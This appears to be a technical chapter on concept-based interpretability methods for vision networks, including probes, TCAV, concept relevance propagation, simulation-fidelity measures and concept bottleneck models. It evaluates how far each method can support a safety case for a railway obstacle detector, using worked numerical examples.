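4. An engineer types a word, the VLM turns it into a vector in the same space, and the software returns the neurons whose vectors point in the most similar direction. It first subtracts each neuron's similarity to an empty phrase, because some neurons are a little similar to any text.

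In a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, a search for "person" found one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin, and a search for "watermark" found neurons for text superimposed on photographs. Dreyer and colleagues also compiled a list of concepts for the class "ox" and found no neuron for two breeds on it, Angus and Hereford. A manufacturer could compare the ODD with the detector's neurons in the same way to list the entries that need a closer look.

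For an audit, the engineer lists the concepts that the network should use for a class and, separately, those it should not. Each neuron receives a score for its highest similarity to a concept on either list, and a relevance value for how much it contributes to the class. For "ox", the expected list contained curved horns and a wide muzzle. The audit also found relevant neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, since many of the training photographs show farmers working with oxen.

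To test whether this mattered, the team generated images of these elements without an ox and used the AUC to measure how well the network's "ox" output separated them from real ox pictures. The AUC is the probability that a random ox picture gets a higher "ox" output than a random picture without an ox. With only one of the three elements, the AUC was above 0.98, so the network was rarely misled. With all three, it fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

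The team then audited 26 further classes, and every class had at least one relevant neuron that matched no expected concept. The network also used snow to recognise "shovel" and children to recognise "screwdriver". A strict pass mark would therefore be unrealistic for ordinary networks, at least for classifiers trained on web photographs. For the regional train, "orange vest" would belong on the list of undesired concepts, and an audit might show that the network relies on it before anyone thinks of testing a person without a vest.

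The method works best when each neuron responds to one thing. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the average of such a neuron's top images describes none of those things well. Dreyer and colleagues found this more often in narrow networks and vision transformers than in wide convolutional networks. If the dataset contains no images of children in fog, none can appear among a neuron's top images, so a search for that concept will fail even if the network encodes it.

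### Translating activations into CLIP's space

SemanticLens describes neurons one at a time. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, translated a network's whole activation list instead. They passed the same images through a ResNet18 classifier and through CLIP, and fitted a formula that predicts CLIP's vector **z** from the ResNet's activations **a**:

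**z** = *M***a** + **d**

Here *M* is a 512-by-512 table of weights and **d** is a list of constants. After fitting, the formula's only input is the ResNet's activations. The engineer can compare its output with CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a metallic object" to get a concept score without labelling any images. The fit explained 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors for test images (*R*² = 0.786).

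Con_spec is a small formal language built on top of this. Its main statement compares how strongly two concepts match the same image. For example, *predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears* means that whenever the network classifies an image as a truck, the image must match wheels more strongly than ears. A rail engineer might write *predict(obstacle) ⟹ child > bush* for a set of images with children on the track. The dataset had ten classes and 18 attributes, which gave 522 such comparisons.

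Because the last stage of this ResNet is also linear, a solver can check a statement for every possible list of activations within a region, not just for sampled images. Mangal and colleagues first defined the region for "truck" as a box spanning the lowest to the highest value of each activation over all images that the network classified as trucks. This box contains many combinations of values that no photograph would produce, and the solver found violations in it. Smaller boxes gave smaller violations. Three of them had none, but each of those contained only one image. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the properties hold only in small regions. Calling such results "proof" in a safety case would therefore greatly overstate what the method has shown so far.

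The formula loses about a fifth of the variation in CLIP's vectors, and nobody knows in advance whether "fog" lies in that fifth. In one test, the ResNet misclassified an image of a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the plane correctly from the image itself, but as a ship from the translated activations. The researchers give this as evidence that the translation is imperfect. For an assessor it is also somewhat reassuring, because the translated vector reproduced the ResNet's error rather than CLIP's correct answer.

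*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) also translates in the opposite direction, using a method called TextCAVs. It maps CLIP's vector for a phrase into the activation space of the network under examination, where the vector serves as a CAV. Nicolson used TextCAVs to debug a classifier for chest X-rays, a field where labelled concept images are scarce.

### Whether the probe has learned the concept itself

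A probe is a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned from its example images more than what the detector learned in training. This risk is greatest with video, because a camera on a train records many nearly identical frames.

A control task can reveal whether a probe is recognising places instead of the concept. The engineer takes recordings from 40 stretches of line, tosses a coin for each stretch, and labels all its frames "heads" or "tails". The engineer trains a probe on half of the frames from every stretch and tests it on the other half. Because the labels are random, a probe that reaches 85% accuracy has learned to recognise the stretches by their scenery. A "child" probe that scores 90% with the same division of frames is then weak evidence that the model encodes the concept, because the probe could have done nearly as well by remembering where the children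 were standing. The engineer can prevent this by putting each stretch entirely into either the training set or the test set. Coin-toss labels should then give about 50%, and if they don't, information is still leaking between the sets.

A second baseline uses a network of the same design with random weights. Random filters still preserve much of the information in an image, particularly brightness and coarse texture. A probe for "darkness", which can be detected from brightness alone, might reach 97% accuracy on the trained detector and 95% on the random one, so training would have added almost nothing. The gap should be much larger for "child".

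Nicolson compares his concept vectors with two further baselines, vectors from probes trained on random images and random directions. These show what value a measure takes when there is no concept. A safety case should report such baselines next to every score, since a score of 87% is stronger evidence against a baseline of 50% than against one of 80%.

### Layers, correlated concepts and image position

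Even a probe that passes these controls may not measure the concept it is labelled with. Nicolson and colleagues examined three ways this happens, using photographs, images of skin lesions and Elements, a dataset of simple artificial shapes. The researchers set the colour, texture and position of each shape in Elements, so they know which concepts determine the class.

**The vector depends on the layer.** An engineer can compute a CAV for "child" in layer 8 and another in layer 20. If the two vectors represented the same thing, adding the first to the activations in layer 8 would have the same effect on the layers after 20 as adding the second in layer 20. Nicolson and colleagues tested this and found that it doesn't hold for CAVs. They recommend computing CAVs for several layers. The manufacturer should report the scores for all of them, because the best of ten scores will be partly luck.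 If only one layer can be used, the engineer should choose it on one set of images and compute the score on another.

*Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) reports that similar concepts appeared at a similar relative depth in three detectors of different design, for instance two thirds of the way through the network. An engineer who replaces one detector with another can therefore choose in advance which layer to examine for a concept.

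**The vector can mix concepts.** Nicolson and colleagues call it entanglement when a vector labelled "child" also represents another concept, such as the level crossings where the children in the example images stood. An engineer can look for it by comparing the CAVs of different concepts, since two that point in similar directions probably share some of their meaning. A more direct check tests the probe on all four combinations of two concepts. With invented figures for the share of images in which the probe answers "child":

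| | Child present | No child |
|---|---|---|
| **Level crossing** | 94% | 58% |
| **Open line** | 71% | 6% |

The child makes a difference in both rows, so the probe responds to children. But a level crossing without a child still triggers it more than half the time. The probe would be 94% accurate on a test set with only the upper left and lower right cells, but it is 75% accurate when all four cells appear in equal numbers.

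The mixing may come from the probe's images, in which case balancing them will remove most of it. It may also come from the detector's own training images. If those showed children mainly at level crossings, the two concepts may share a direction inside the detector, and balancing the probe's images won't separate them. That entanglement would be a finding about the detector, and probably a more useful one than the score. In a melanoma classifier, Nicolson and colleagues found concepts so entangled that the explanations were uninterpretable. They also found that the choice of negative images considerably changed what the vectors meant.

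**The vector can depend on position.** A probe on the full activation grid has separate weights for each position in the image. If all its example children stand on the left, it learns "child on the left" and may miss one on the right. The engineer can check for this by adding up the size of the weights at each position and plotting the totals as an image, where a lopsided pattern is easy to see. Adding mirrored copies of the training images reduces left-right bias, but not the bias that arises when children always appear at the same height in the frame.

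In their comparison of three detectors, Mikriukov and colleagues avoided the problem by averaging each filter map over all positions before training the probe. The score then no longer depends on where the child is. However, in a grid of 20 by 20 positions, a distant child who affects only one position changes the average by 1/400 of the local change, which may be indistinguishable from noise. The averaged score also can't show whether a child is on the track or on the platform. For small objects, a mask method that uses the same weights at every position is better.

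### When the vision-language model is wrong

Text searches and translated activations depend on a VLM that may misjudge the images. A phrase such as "child in a dark coat beside a rail at night" is unlike the captions most VLMs learn from. If the VLM misjudges the images, the engineer would see a low score for the detector because of an error in the VLM.

Before verifying anything, Mangal and colleagues checked how well the VLM represented the concepts. For each class, they measured how often concepts scored in the expected order on test images, such as wheels above wings in pictures of trucks. The order held consistently for trucks, except in comparisons involving the concept "text". They advise against verifying any concept that the VLM represents badly. A railway manufacturer could run the same test on a few hundred human-labelled images. If an entry in the operational design domain failed,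 the manufacturer could drop it from this method but would still have to address it in the safety case.

SemanticLens also accepts an image as the query instead of a phrase. If the word "child" and verified pictures of children lead to different neurons, at least one query is unreliable. A specialised VLM may help where a general one is too weak. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions to examine their melanoma classifier. Training such a model for tracks at night would first require collecting images and captions.

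### Why a low score does not prove absence

A low score can come from the detector, the probe, the layer or the images. The probe, for example, may be too simple. If a layer has two activations, images with a child might make both high or both low, while images without a child make one high and the other low. The activations then fully determine whether a child is present, but no straight line separates the two groups of images, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A probe with one extra layer would succeed. However, a more powerful probe can learn more of the concept by itself instead of reading it from the detector, so each such probe needs a new set of controls.

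Low resolution can also lower the score. In deep layers, one grid position often covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels. If a distant child fills 200 pixels and the mask marks only the position that contains the child, the IoU is 200/1,024 ≈ 0.20. The detector may still have located the child as precisely as the train needs.

A neuron search may miss a concept that is spread over many neurons, none of which stands out. The melanoma classifier gives some evidence of this. Its training data had led it to use irrelevant features such as reddish skin, plasters and rulers. Dreyer and colleagues found that 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer corresponded to such features, and removed those neurons. The network remained sensitive to the features, and tinting the images red still lowered accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20 percentage points. Other neurons that the search had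 not labelled must have been passing on information about redness. Retraining on altered images did reduce the effect.

A manufacturer should therefore try other layers, separate clusters and a slightly stronger probe with controls before concluding from a low score that its detector lacks a concept. If the detector reports an obstacle for nearly every child on the track and nothing for the matching images of empty track, the difference must have reached the last layer before the output, whatever the probe's score. The outputs can't show in the same way that the detector distinguishes a child from an adult, because it reports an obstacle for both and may have discarded the difference in an earlier layer.

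## Scores for whether the output depends on a concept

A detector can encode the concept "child" without its output depending on it. In a made-up example, the last layer before a very simple obstacle detector's output computes two numbers. The number *a*₁ is 5 when a child is in view and 0 otherwise, and *a*₂ is 4 when something orange is in view and 1 otherwise. The output is 2 × *a*₂, and the detector reports an obstacle when the output exceeds 4.

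| Image | *a*₁ | *a*₂ | Output | Obstacle reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child in an orange vest | 5 | 4 | 8 | yes |
| Child in a dark coat | 5 | 1 | 2 | no |
| Adult in an orange vest | 0 | 4 | 8 | yes |
| Empty track | 0 | 1 | 2 | no |

A probe that labels an image "child" whenever *a*₁ is above 2.5 classifies all four images correctly, so the encoding score is perfect. But *a*₁ has no influence on the detector's output, and the detector misses the child in the dark coat.

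A real network can come close to this state. Engineers usually start from a network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs, so its layers may separate children from adults before it processes any railway images. If orange vests alone keep the training error low on the railway images, the weights on the child feature may stay near zero. Schwalbe's eye-detecting monitor used the same kind of gap between what a network represents and what its output depends on.

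Premise 3 of the manufacturer's argument is that the output depends on the concept in the right way. Supporting this premise requires a dependence score or, preferably, an experiment.

### The TCAV score

Been Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, in 2018. It measures how often a small step along the CAV would raise the output for a class. Let **a** be the activations of one layer for an image, *h* the part of the network after that layer, and **v** the CAV, scaled to length 1. The effect of a small step is the directional derivative

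*S* = ∇*h*(**a**) · **v**

where the gradient ∇*h*(**a**) lists how fast the output rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S* is above zero.

Suppose the CAV for "child" is (0.8, 0.6) and an engineer computes the gradient of the "obstacle" output for five images of people on the track:

| Image | Gradient | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
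| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 |
| 5 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Images 1 and 5 count equally, although the derivative for image 1 is about 16 times as large.

The TCAV score leaves out the size of *S*, which can make it misleading for the detector that ignores children. This detector's gradient is (0, 2) for every image. With the exact CAV, (1, 0), *S* is always zero and so is the TCAV score. But if the children in the example images wore slightly more orange than the people in the negative images, the CAV might be (0.995, 0.1), about 6 degrees off. *S* would then be 0.2 for every image, and the score would rise to 1.0, the maximum. A safety case should therefore report the average size of *S* next to the score and compare it with the average size along other directions. Along the orange direction,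 (0, 1), *S* is 2, ten times as large.

Even a meaningless direction can score high, so the standard safeguard is a significance test against random CAVs, which are trained on random images. In the simple detector, the gradient is the same for every image, so a random direction scores either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Engineers train the concept's CAV many times with different random negative examples, train a similar number of random CAVs, and compare the two groups of scores with a t-test.

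Suppose 20 CAVs for "child" all score 1.0, while ten of the 20 random CAVs score 1 and ten score 0. The averages differ by 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.11, which gives a *t* of about 4.4. This is significant even at a threshold of 0.4%, which is the usual 5% divided by the 13 ODD entries to be tested. But the detector ignores children. All 20 "child" CAVs lean towards orange because they share the same positive images. The test can rule out an arbitrary direction but not one that mixes "child" with something else.

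TCAV suits conditions such as fog even less, because for these the derivative should be close to zero. If fog sharply lowers the detector's confidence in half the images and slightly raises it in the other half, the score is 0.5, which is also the average score for harmless directions.

### Choosing the output, and adding uncertainty

TCAV differentiates a single output of the model. A classifier has one output per class, so the choice is obvious. A detector computes thousands of candidate boxes, each with coordinates and a confidence for each class, and then keeps only the best box from each overlapping group. A sensible choice for a detector is the highest "obstacle" confidence, before filtering, among the candidate boxes that overlap the labelled child. If the engineer used only the boxes that remain after filtering, the score would leave out every child the detector missed.

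*Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* (Sagar, Taparia and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem for robots, whose outputs are often continuous control signals. The user defines an "action concept", a condition on the outputs, for example that the gripper is open and moving down and to the right. For the regional train, the condition could be an obstacle confidence above 0.5 for a box that touches the track.

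Their method, BaTCAVe, also replaces the single CAV with a probability distribution over vectors that separate the example images. The software draws vectors from this distribution, computes a TCAV score for each, and reports the mean and the standard deviation. If three draws score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.28, a warning that the result depends heavily on which of several plausible vectors one uses. Sagar and colleagues read the spread together with the probe's accuracy on new images:

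- If the accuracy is low, nobody should trust the explanation.
- If the accuracy is high but the spread is large, several explanations fit. The two image sets may be too similar, or the images may lack variety.
- If the accuracy is high and the spread is small, they consider the explanation highly trustworthy.

They leave the exact limits to the user, but recommend strict ones for a body that has to approve a new vehicle.

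In one experiment they fine-tuned a network to steer a small wheeled robot, a JetBot, around an orange box, until it classified every validation image correctly. They then described the setup to 20 engineering students with at least a year's experience of training networks, showed them the training images, and asked what the network had learned. Many guessed that it distinguished orange from everything else. BaTCAVe indicated that the network separated dark objects from light ones, and that the box counted as dark. Gradually changing the brightness of the box confirmed that darkness mattered. Methods that highlight important pixels had correctly marked the box, but they didn't show whether its colour, brightness or shape made the difference.

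The experiment is a good reason to test more concepts than the obvious ones. A railway engineer looking through the training images might suspect orange vests and never think to test for the reflective strips on them. But the spread covers only the uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen the example images. If those images mix "child" with "level crossing", the plausible vectors may all point in nearly the same mixed direction, and BaTCAVe would class the result as precise.

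### Tracing one detection back through the network

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) works backwards from a single output. It builds on an older technique that divides the output among the previous layer's activations in proportion to their contributions, then divides each share again, layer by layer, down to the pixels. Suppose an "obstacle" output of 10 gets 6 units from a filter that responds to small human shapes, 3 from one that responds to orange and 1 from one that responds to level-crossing barriers. An ordinary heatmap would add all three together. CRP follows each filter's share separately, so it produces a heatmap and a number for each filter.

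TCAV starts with a concept that someone has illustrated with examples, while CRP starts with the filters the network has learned, which a person must then name from the images that activate them most. CRP can therefore reveal a concept that nobody thought to test.

L-CRP extends the method to detection and segmentation. It starts from the class confidence of one predicted box, or from the pixels that a segmentation model assigned to one class, so each object gets its own explanation. An ordinary heatmap for a detected person often looks much like the person's box, so it adds little. L-CRP separates the concepts, which made it possible to locate background features that the models used to recognise an object.

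Whether reliance on a background feature is a fault depends on the feature. An obstacle detector has to use the rails, but if much of the relevance for a detected child lies on a crossing barrier, the detector may miss the same child on open line. The engineer should test that directly, because the relevance figures only divide up the output that the network actually produced. They don't predict its output without the barrier, when other filters might or might not make up for the loss.

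### C-DFF: the same evidence in simulation and reality?

Manufacturers test many situations in simulation because they cannot stage them all in reality, such as a child on the track in every kind of weather. The results apply to the real world only if the perception model relies on the same evidence in a simulated image as in a real one. *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025) proposed checking this by directly comparing maps of the evidence. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, adds named concepts and describes the resulting method as a diagnostic for finding out what a simulator gets wrong.

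For each image, the software first computes an evidence map. It changes the pixels step by step, aiming to shift the model's output by 0.1 while altering the image as little as possible. With *x* for the original image, *x*′ for the altered one and *s* for a one-number summary of the output, it minimises

(*s*(*x*′) − *s*target)² + *w* · mean|*x*′ − *x*| + *λ* · TV(*x*′)

The middle term penalises large changes, and the total variation (TV) penalises speckled ones. The evidence map shows the size of the final change at each pixel. If a small change to part of the image was enough to change the output, the model was presumably relying on that part.

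Next, a separate segmentation network, Mask2Former, assigns every pixel to one of 19 concepts from the Cityscapes street-scene dataset, such as road, building, person or sky. The software reduces both maps to a grid of 16 by 16 cells. If *A*ₖ is the number of cells labelled with concept *k*, and *B*ₖ is the sum of the evidence in those cells, the importance of the concept is

*c*ₖ = *B*ₖ / max(1, *A*ₖ)

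which is simply the average evidence per cell, with the maximum there to avoid dividing by zero. The C-DFF value for a pair of images is the average squared difference over all concepts:

C-DFF = (1/19) · Σₖ (*c*ₖ,real − *c*ₖ,simulated)²

If road covers 80 cells, with total evidence of 1.6 in the real image and 2.4 in the simulated one, its importance is 0.02 in the real image and 0.03 in the simulated one. That difference of 0.01 adds 0.0001/19, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶, to the score.

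The experiment used 2,126 matched pairs from KITTI, a public set of recordings from a car, and Virtual KITTI 2, which artificially recreates some of the same drives from the same camera positions. It used three drives to set thresholds and two to test them. The three models stayed unchanged throughout the study. One predicts a steering angle. The other two, both parts of a network called YOLOP, mark the drivable area and the lane lines.

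| Model | Threshold passed by 90% of calibration pairs | Value below which 90% of test pairs fell | More important in simulation | Less important in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 4.06 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.36 × 10⁻⁴ | terrain, wall, sky | traffic sign, truck, building |
| Drivable area | 3.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.67 × 10⁻⁴ | car, pole, wall | building, fence, truck |
| Lane lines | 4.40 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.53 × 10⁻⁵ | wall, sky, pole | terrain, fence, traffic sign |

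For the drivable-area model, the average C-DFF was 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ and 97.0% of the test pairs stayed below the threshold. For the other two models, slightly under 90% of the pairs did. The largest average shifts were in the steering model, where terrain gained 0.0097 and traffic signs lost 0.0090. Given these shifts, a simulation engineer could check how the simulator renders grass verges and signs.

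The pass rates do not show that the mismatch is small, because a threshold at the 90th percentile will pass about 90% of similar pairs however large the mismatch is. Safaei and colleagues likewise call the thresholds "operational summaries for a fixed split, not safety guarantees".

Another weakness of the steering results is that the maps often come from searches that missed their target. In a check on 50 simulated images per model, every search finished without a numerical failure. But the steering model's output ended a median distance of 0.404 from its target, when the aim was to move it by only 0.1. For the drivable-area and lane-line models, the median distance was below 0.01. The shifts for terrain and traffic signs are based on these steering maps.

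The segmentation network also introduces errors. If it labels a snow-covered bank as "sky", evidence from the bank counts towards sky. Virtual KITTI 2 comes with correct labels, so Safaei and colleagues could use those instead of the network's labels for the simulated images. This raised the lane-line model's value from 2.28 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.52 × 10⁻⁵, or by about 10%. They had no correct labels for the real images, and the two sets of label names match only roughly.

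Small objects are the most likely to be missed. YOLOP works on images of 640 by 384 pixels, so each grid cell covers 40 by 24 pixels, or 960 in total, and takes its label from only one of them. A distant child who fills 200 pixels would be labelled only about one time in five. For the regional train, "person" would often be missing from the list of concepts in images of distant people, where it matters most.

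A low C-DFF value also does little to show whether premise 3 holds. It indicates that the model uses similar evidence in both images, so a detector that relies on orange vests in both simulation and reality would get a very low value.

### When two explanations of the same model disagree

In a follow-up study, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested how far the evidence maps can be trusted by recomputing the distances between real and simulated images with a second explanation method, a plain gradient map. If both methods measured what the model relies on, they should rank the image pairs in much the same order. The rank correlation (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) was 0.874 for the drivable-area model, but only 0.128 for steering and 0.109 for lane lines.

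This is a serious problem for using dependence scores in a safety case, because a manufacturer could change the findings for two of the three models by choosing the other method. Safaei and colleagues conclude that the distances are good for screening a whole set of images but not for precise scores. An assessor could reasonably require two explanation methods for every dependence claim and disregard any claim on which the methods disagree.

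The same study contains the best evidence that such maps can detect when a model relies on the wrong part of the image. The researchers trained two copies of the steering model on images with a small patch in the top left corner. For one copy, the patch's brightness indicated the correct steering angle and the road did not, while for the other the patch was uninformative. On 60 new frames, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model's output, which meant that comparing outputs could not distinguish them. The evidence maps did differ. Their concentration on the patch was 3.5 times the level expected by chance for the copy that used the patch, and 0.7 times for the copy that used the road.

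This resembles the detector that ignores children, although the researchers did not test whether the copy that used the patch still encoded the road. It was also an easy case, with a single fixed patch away from the road, and a similar construction did not work for the two YOLOP models.

### Removing the concept from the activations

Gradients describe only the effect of a tiny step away from the present activations, and C-DFF's target of 0.1 is not a large step either. Suppose a detector adds up its evidence to a total *z* and converts it to a confidence with the usual S-shaped curve. With a child in view, *z* is 6 and the confidence is 99.8%. Without the child, *z* is −2 and the confidence is 12%. The curve's slope at *z* = 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient is small even though the confidence depends heavily on the child. Gradients can understate this dependence more as the detector becomes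 more certain.

An intervention avoids this by making the whole change and running the rest of the network. One kind removes the concept's direction from the activations:

**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **v**) **v**

In the two-number layer from the previous section, the CAV, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, −0.71). Removing this direction changes both (3, 1), from an image with a child, and (1, 3), from an image without one, to (2, 2). The values for the other two images, (4, 2) and (2, 4), both become (3, 3). A linear probe can no longer tell the two groups apart. If the detector still reports an obstacle for the images with a child, that direction was not necessary for the report.

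The test identifies the detector that ignores children, even when it uses the slightly tilted CAV that gave this detector a perfect TCAV score. For the child in the orange vest, the output falls from 8 to 6.9, which is above the threshold of 4, so the detector still reports an obstacle. Removing the orange direction lowers the output to 0.

A drop in the output after a concept's direction is removed is informative only when compared with a control, such as removing a random direction of similar strength, because the altered activations may be unlike any that a photograph would produce. The absence of a drop is even weaker evidence, because other directions may carry the same information, as in the melanoma classifier that Dreyer and colleagues examined.

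### Editing the image

Editing the image itself avoids artificial activations and needs no CAV. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) presents SeFaR, a testing tool that does this for concepts that should not affect the output. The user writes a requirement with a condition and an expected response, for example that the car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres in the same lane. The user also lists features irrelevant to the requirement, from general to specific, such as the other vehicle's colour and then individual colours. SeFaR takes images on which the tested model behaves correctly and uses an image-editing model to change one feature at a time. When the response becomes wrong, a VLM compares the original and edited images and describes what changed, and the next round tests the features it named.

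The tests covered a driving model trained in a simulator, a person and cone detector for a NASA rover, and a model that finds large rocks on Mars. They started from 100 images per requirement, with ten edits of each image for every feature. According to separate checking models, 93.4% of the edited images still met the condition.

For the requirement about the vehicle ahead, turning that vehicle green made the driving model fail by accelerating in 39.7% of tests. Turning it blue caused failures in 11.3% of tests, and changing it to a truck caused failures in 10.5%. A green truck caused failures in 25.5%, fewer than green alone, so the effects of two concepts can't simply be added. For another requirement, which forbids steering left from the leftmost lane, the VLM itself had proposed two features, lighting and traffic-light poles. Changing the lighting caused failures in 29.1% of tests, changing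 the poles in 26.7%, and changing both in 51.3%.

On average, 16.3% of the tests exposed a failure. This average excludes combinations of requirement and feature for which the first round found no failures, so the rate across all combinations tried was lower. When the editor changed the whole background, the driving model passed only 9.7% of the tests for the left-lane requirement. The model was trained on simulator images, so some of these failures may come from the look of the edited images rather than the new background. Running each image through the editor with an instruction to change nothing visible would show how many do.

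For the regional train, an engineer can test invariance by turning an orange vest grey or adding fog and checking that the output stays the same. To test whether the output depends on an object in the ODD, such as a child, the engineer has to remove only that object and check that the model no longer detects an obstacle. If it still does, something else in the scene was causing the detection.

### Searching for violations of a rule

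Edits cover only the changes that somebody, or some VLM, can put into words. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose a direct search for images on which a network contradicts a rule, such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". They attach linear probes for "red" and "octagonal" to the network's layers, and turn the rule into a formula that yields a degree of truth between 0 and 1. One simple version for the train's rule "child implies obstacle" is

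truth = 1 − child × (1 − obstacle)

With scores of 0.9 for "child" and 0.95 for "obstacle", the rule "if child, then obstacle" has a truth value of 0.955. The software then adjusts the pixels slightly to lower this value. If "child" stays at 0.9 while "obstacle" falls to 0.2, the truth value drops to 0.28, and the engineer has an image in which the network still detects a child but no obstacle.

An ordinary search for adversarial examples (tiny pixel changes that alter the output) would also accept images in which the network no longer registers the child. The rule excludes those images, and Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that it can reduce but never increase the number of outputs that count as violations. They expect this to make the search more efficient and the examples more useful for retraining, but the experiments in their position paper are only planned.

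The method fits premise 3 well because it looks for cases where the model encodes a concept but its output doesn't depend on it. The detector that ignores children violates the rule when shown a child in a dark coat, so no search is needed in that case. However, a violation may also come from an error in the probe. A small change to the pixels can make the probe detect a child in something that no longer looks like one, so a person has to inspect each example. Because the search looks for the worst case, it also doesn't measure how often cameras would produce such an image on a real line.

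### Dependence of the wrong kind

Even a detector whose output demonstrably depends on "child" can depend on it in the wrong way. With invented figures for the share of images in which the train's detector reports an obstacle on the track:

| | On the track | On the platform |
|---|---|---|
| **Child** | 96% | 93% |
| **Nobody** | 2% | 2% |

The TCAV score would probably be high here, removing the child from the image would stop the alarm, and the rule "child implies obstacle" would hold almost everywhere. But this detector responds to children wherever they are, so the train would brake at nearly every station where a child is waiting. The operator would then be tempted to raise the alarm threshold, which would make the detector more likely to miss children on the track.

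Before measuring dependence, the manufacturer has to write down which changes in the scene should affect the output and which should not. For example, the output should change when a child steps from the platform onto the track, but not when the child's coat, the light or the weather changes. Each of these changes needs its own pairs of images, because a single dependence score for "child" averages over all of them.

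## Models built to predict concepts first

The detectors discussed so far learned their task first, and engineers looked for concepts in them afterwards. A concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has the concepts built in. It consists of two networks in sequence. The concept predictor *g* takes the image *x* and outputs a value for each concept on a fixed list. The label predictor *f* receives only those values and computes the final answer:

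label = *f*(*g*(*x*))

For the regional train, *g* might output "child: yes, on the track: yes, fog: no", and *f* would turn this list into "obstacle". Because "child" is one of the outputs of *g*, an engineer can count how often it is right without needing a probe to find it. The engineer can also test whether *f* depends on "child" by changing it from yes to no, running *f* again and checking whether the output is still "obstacle". Three yes-or-no concepts give only eight possible lists, so the engineer can try them all.

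This makes premises 2 and 3 much easier to support, but *g* is still an ordinary network and may output "child" in response to an orange vest.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent training:** *f* learns from the concept labels that people gave the images.
- **Sequential training:** engineers train *g* first, and *f* then learns from the outputs of *g*, including its mistakes.
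- **Joint training:** both learn at once by reducing a weighted sum of the concept error and the label error. If the concept error has a small weight, *g* can give up some concept accuracy to get more labels right.

### Traffic signs as lists of concepts

In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) tried using a CBM as a source of safety evidence, which they believe nobody had done before. Their example is a motorway system that hands control back to the driver when it recognises a roadwork sign, so the dangerous error is missing a sign.

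They used a public collection of German traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes. They listed the features of each sign, which gave 43 concepts (matching the number of classes by coincidence) in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. A roadwork sign, for instance, is white and triangular, with a red border and a construction-site symbol. They trained the model sequentially and passed only yes-or-no values to *f*, counting any output of *g* above 0.5 as a yes. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network of the same design as *g* to predict the class directly. They repeated the experiment 50 times with different random starting values.

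| | CBM, average | Ordinary network, average | CBM, best | Ordinary network, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% | 98.15% | 99.55% |
| Precision | 96.70% | 98.66% | 97.42% | 99.25% |
| Recall | 95.72% | 98.63% | 97.56% | 99.29% |

Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the yes-or-no values and a lack of tuning. They point out that the gap is smaller for the best models, which is true in percentage points but not as a ratio of error rates. The best CBM misclassifies 1.85% of the signs and the best ordinary network 0.45%, a factor of about four, while the average error rates differ by a factor of less than three.

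The best CBM misclassified a single roadwork sign. Its concept predictor found the white colour, the red border and the triangle, but not the symbol, so the model classified it as a yield sign, which has the same features but no symbol. An engineer using an ordinary network would have seen only the wrong label, but with the CBM the engineer can trace the error to one concept and collect more images of construction-site symbols in poor condition.

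### Right labels from wrong concepts

The study also sorted the test signs by whether the label was correct and whether all 43 concept values were correct:

| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Label correct** | 12,288 | 57 |
| **Label wrong** | 0 | 285 |

The zero is less impressive than it looks. The researchers assigned the concepts by class, so all photographs of roadwork signs have the same correct list. To get a zero, *f* only had to learn which list belongs to each of the 43 signs.

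The 57 signs that *f* labelled correctly despite at least one wrong concept matter more. They make up a sixth of the 342 signs with wrong concepts. One was a sign for the end of an 80 km/h limit. *g* reported a red border that the sign doesn't have, perhaps because of the dark background, but *f* still gave the right label. Some tolerance of such errors is useful, just as a reader can understand a misspelled word. But a safety case uses the CBM so that an assessor can trace each label back to the specified features, and for these 57 signs the trace includes at least one wrong concept. Costa de Araujo and colleagues consider such cases particularly worrying.

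They make up only about 0.5% of the correct labels, so the problem is small in this study. It could be much larger on the regional train. There, *f* should report an obstacle whether *g* outputs "child" or "adult", so the train would brake correctly even if *g* mistook a child for an adult, and the braking would not reveal the mistake.

The researchers grade each error by its Hamming distance, the number of concept values the model got wrong for that sign. A badly degraded image of an ice warning, which the model classified as "keep right", has a distance of 7. The count is useful for finding strange images, but it doesn't measure danger. The missed roadwork sign and the speed-limit sign with the imaginary border both have a distance of 1.

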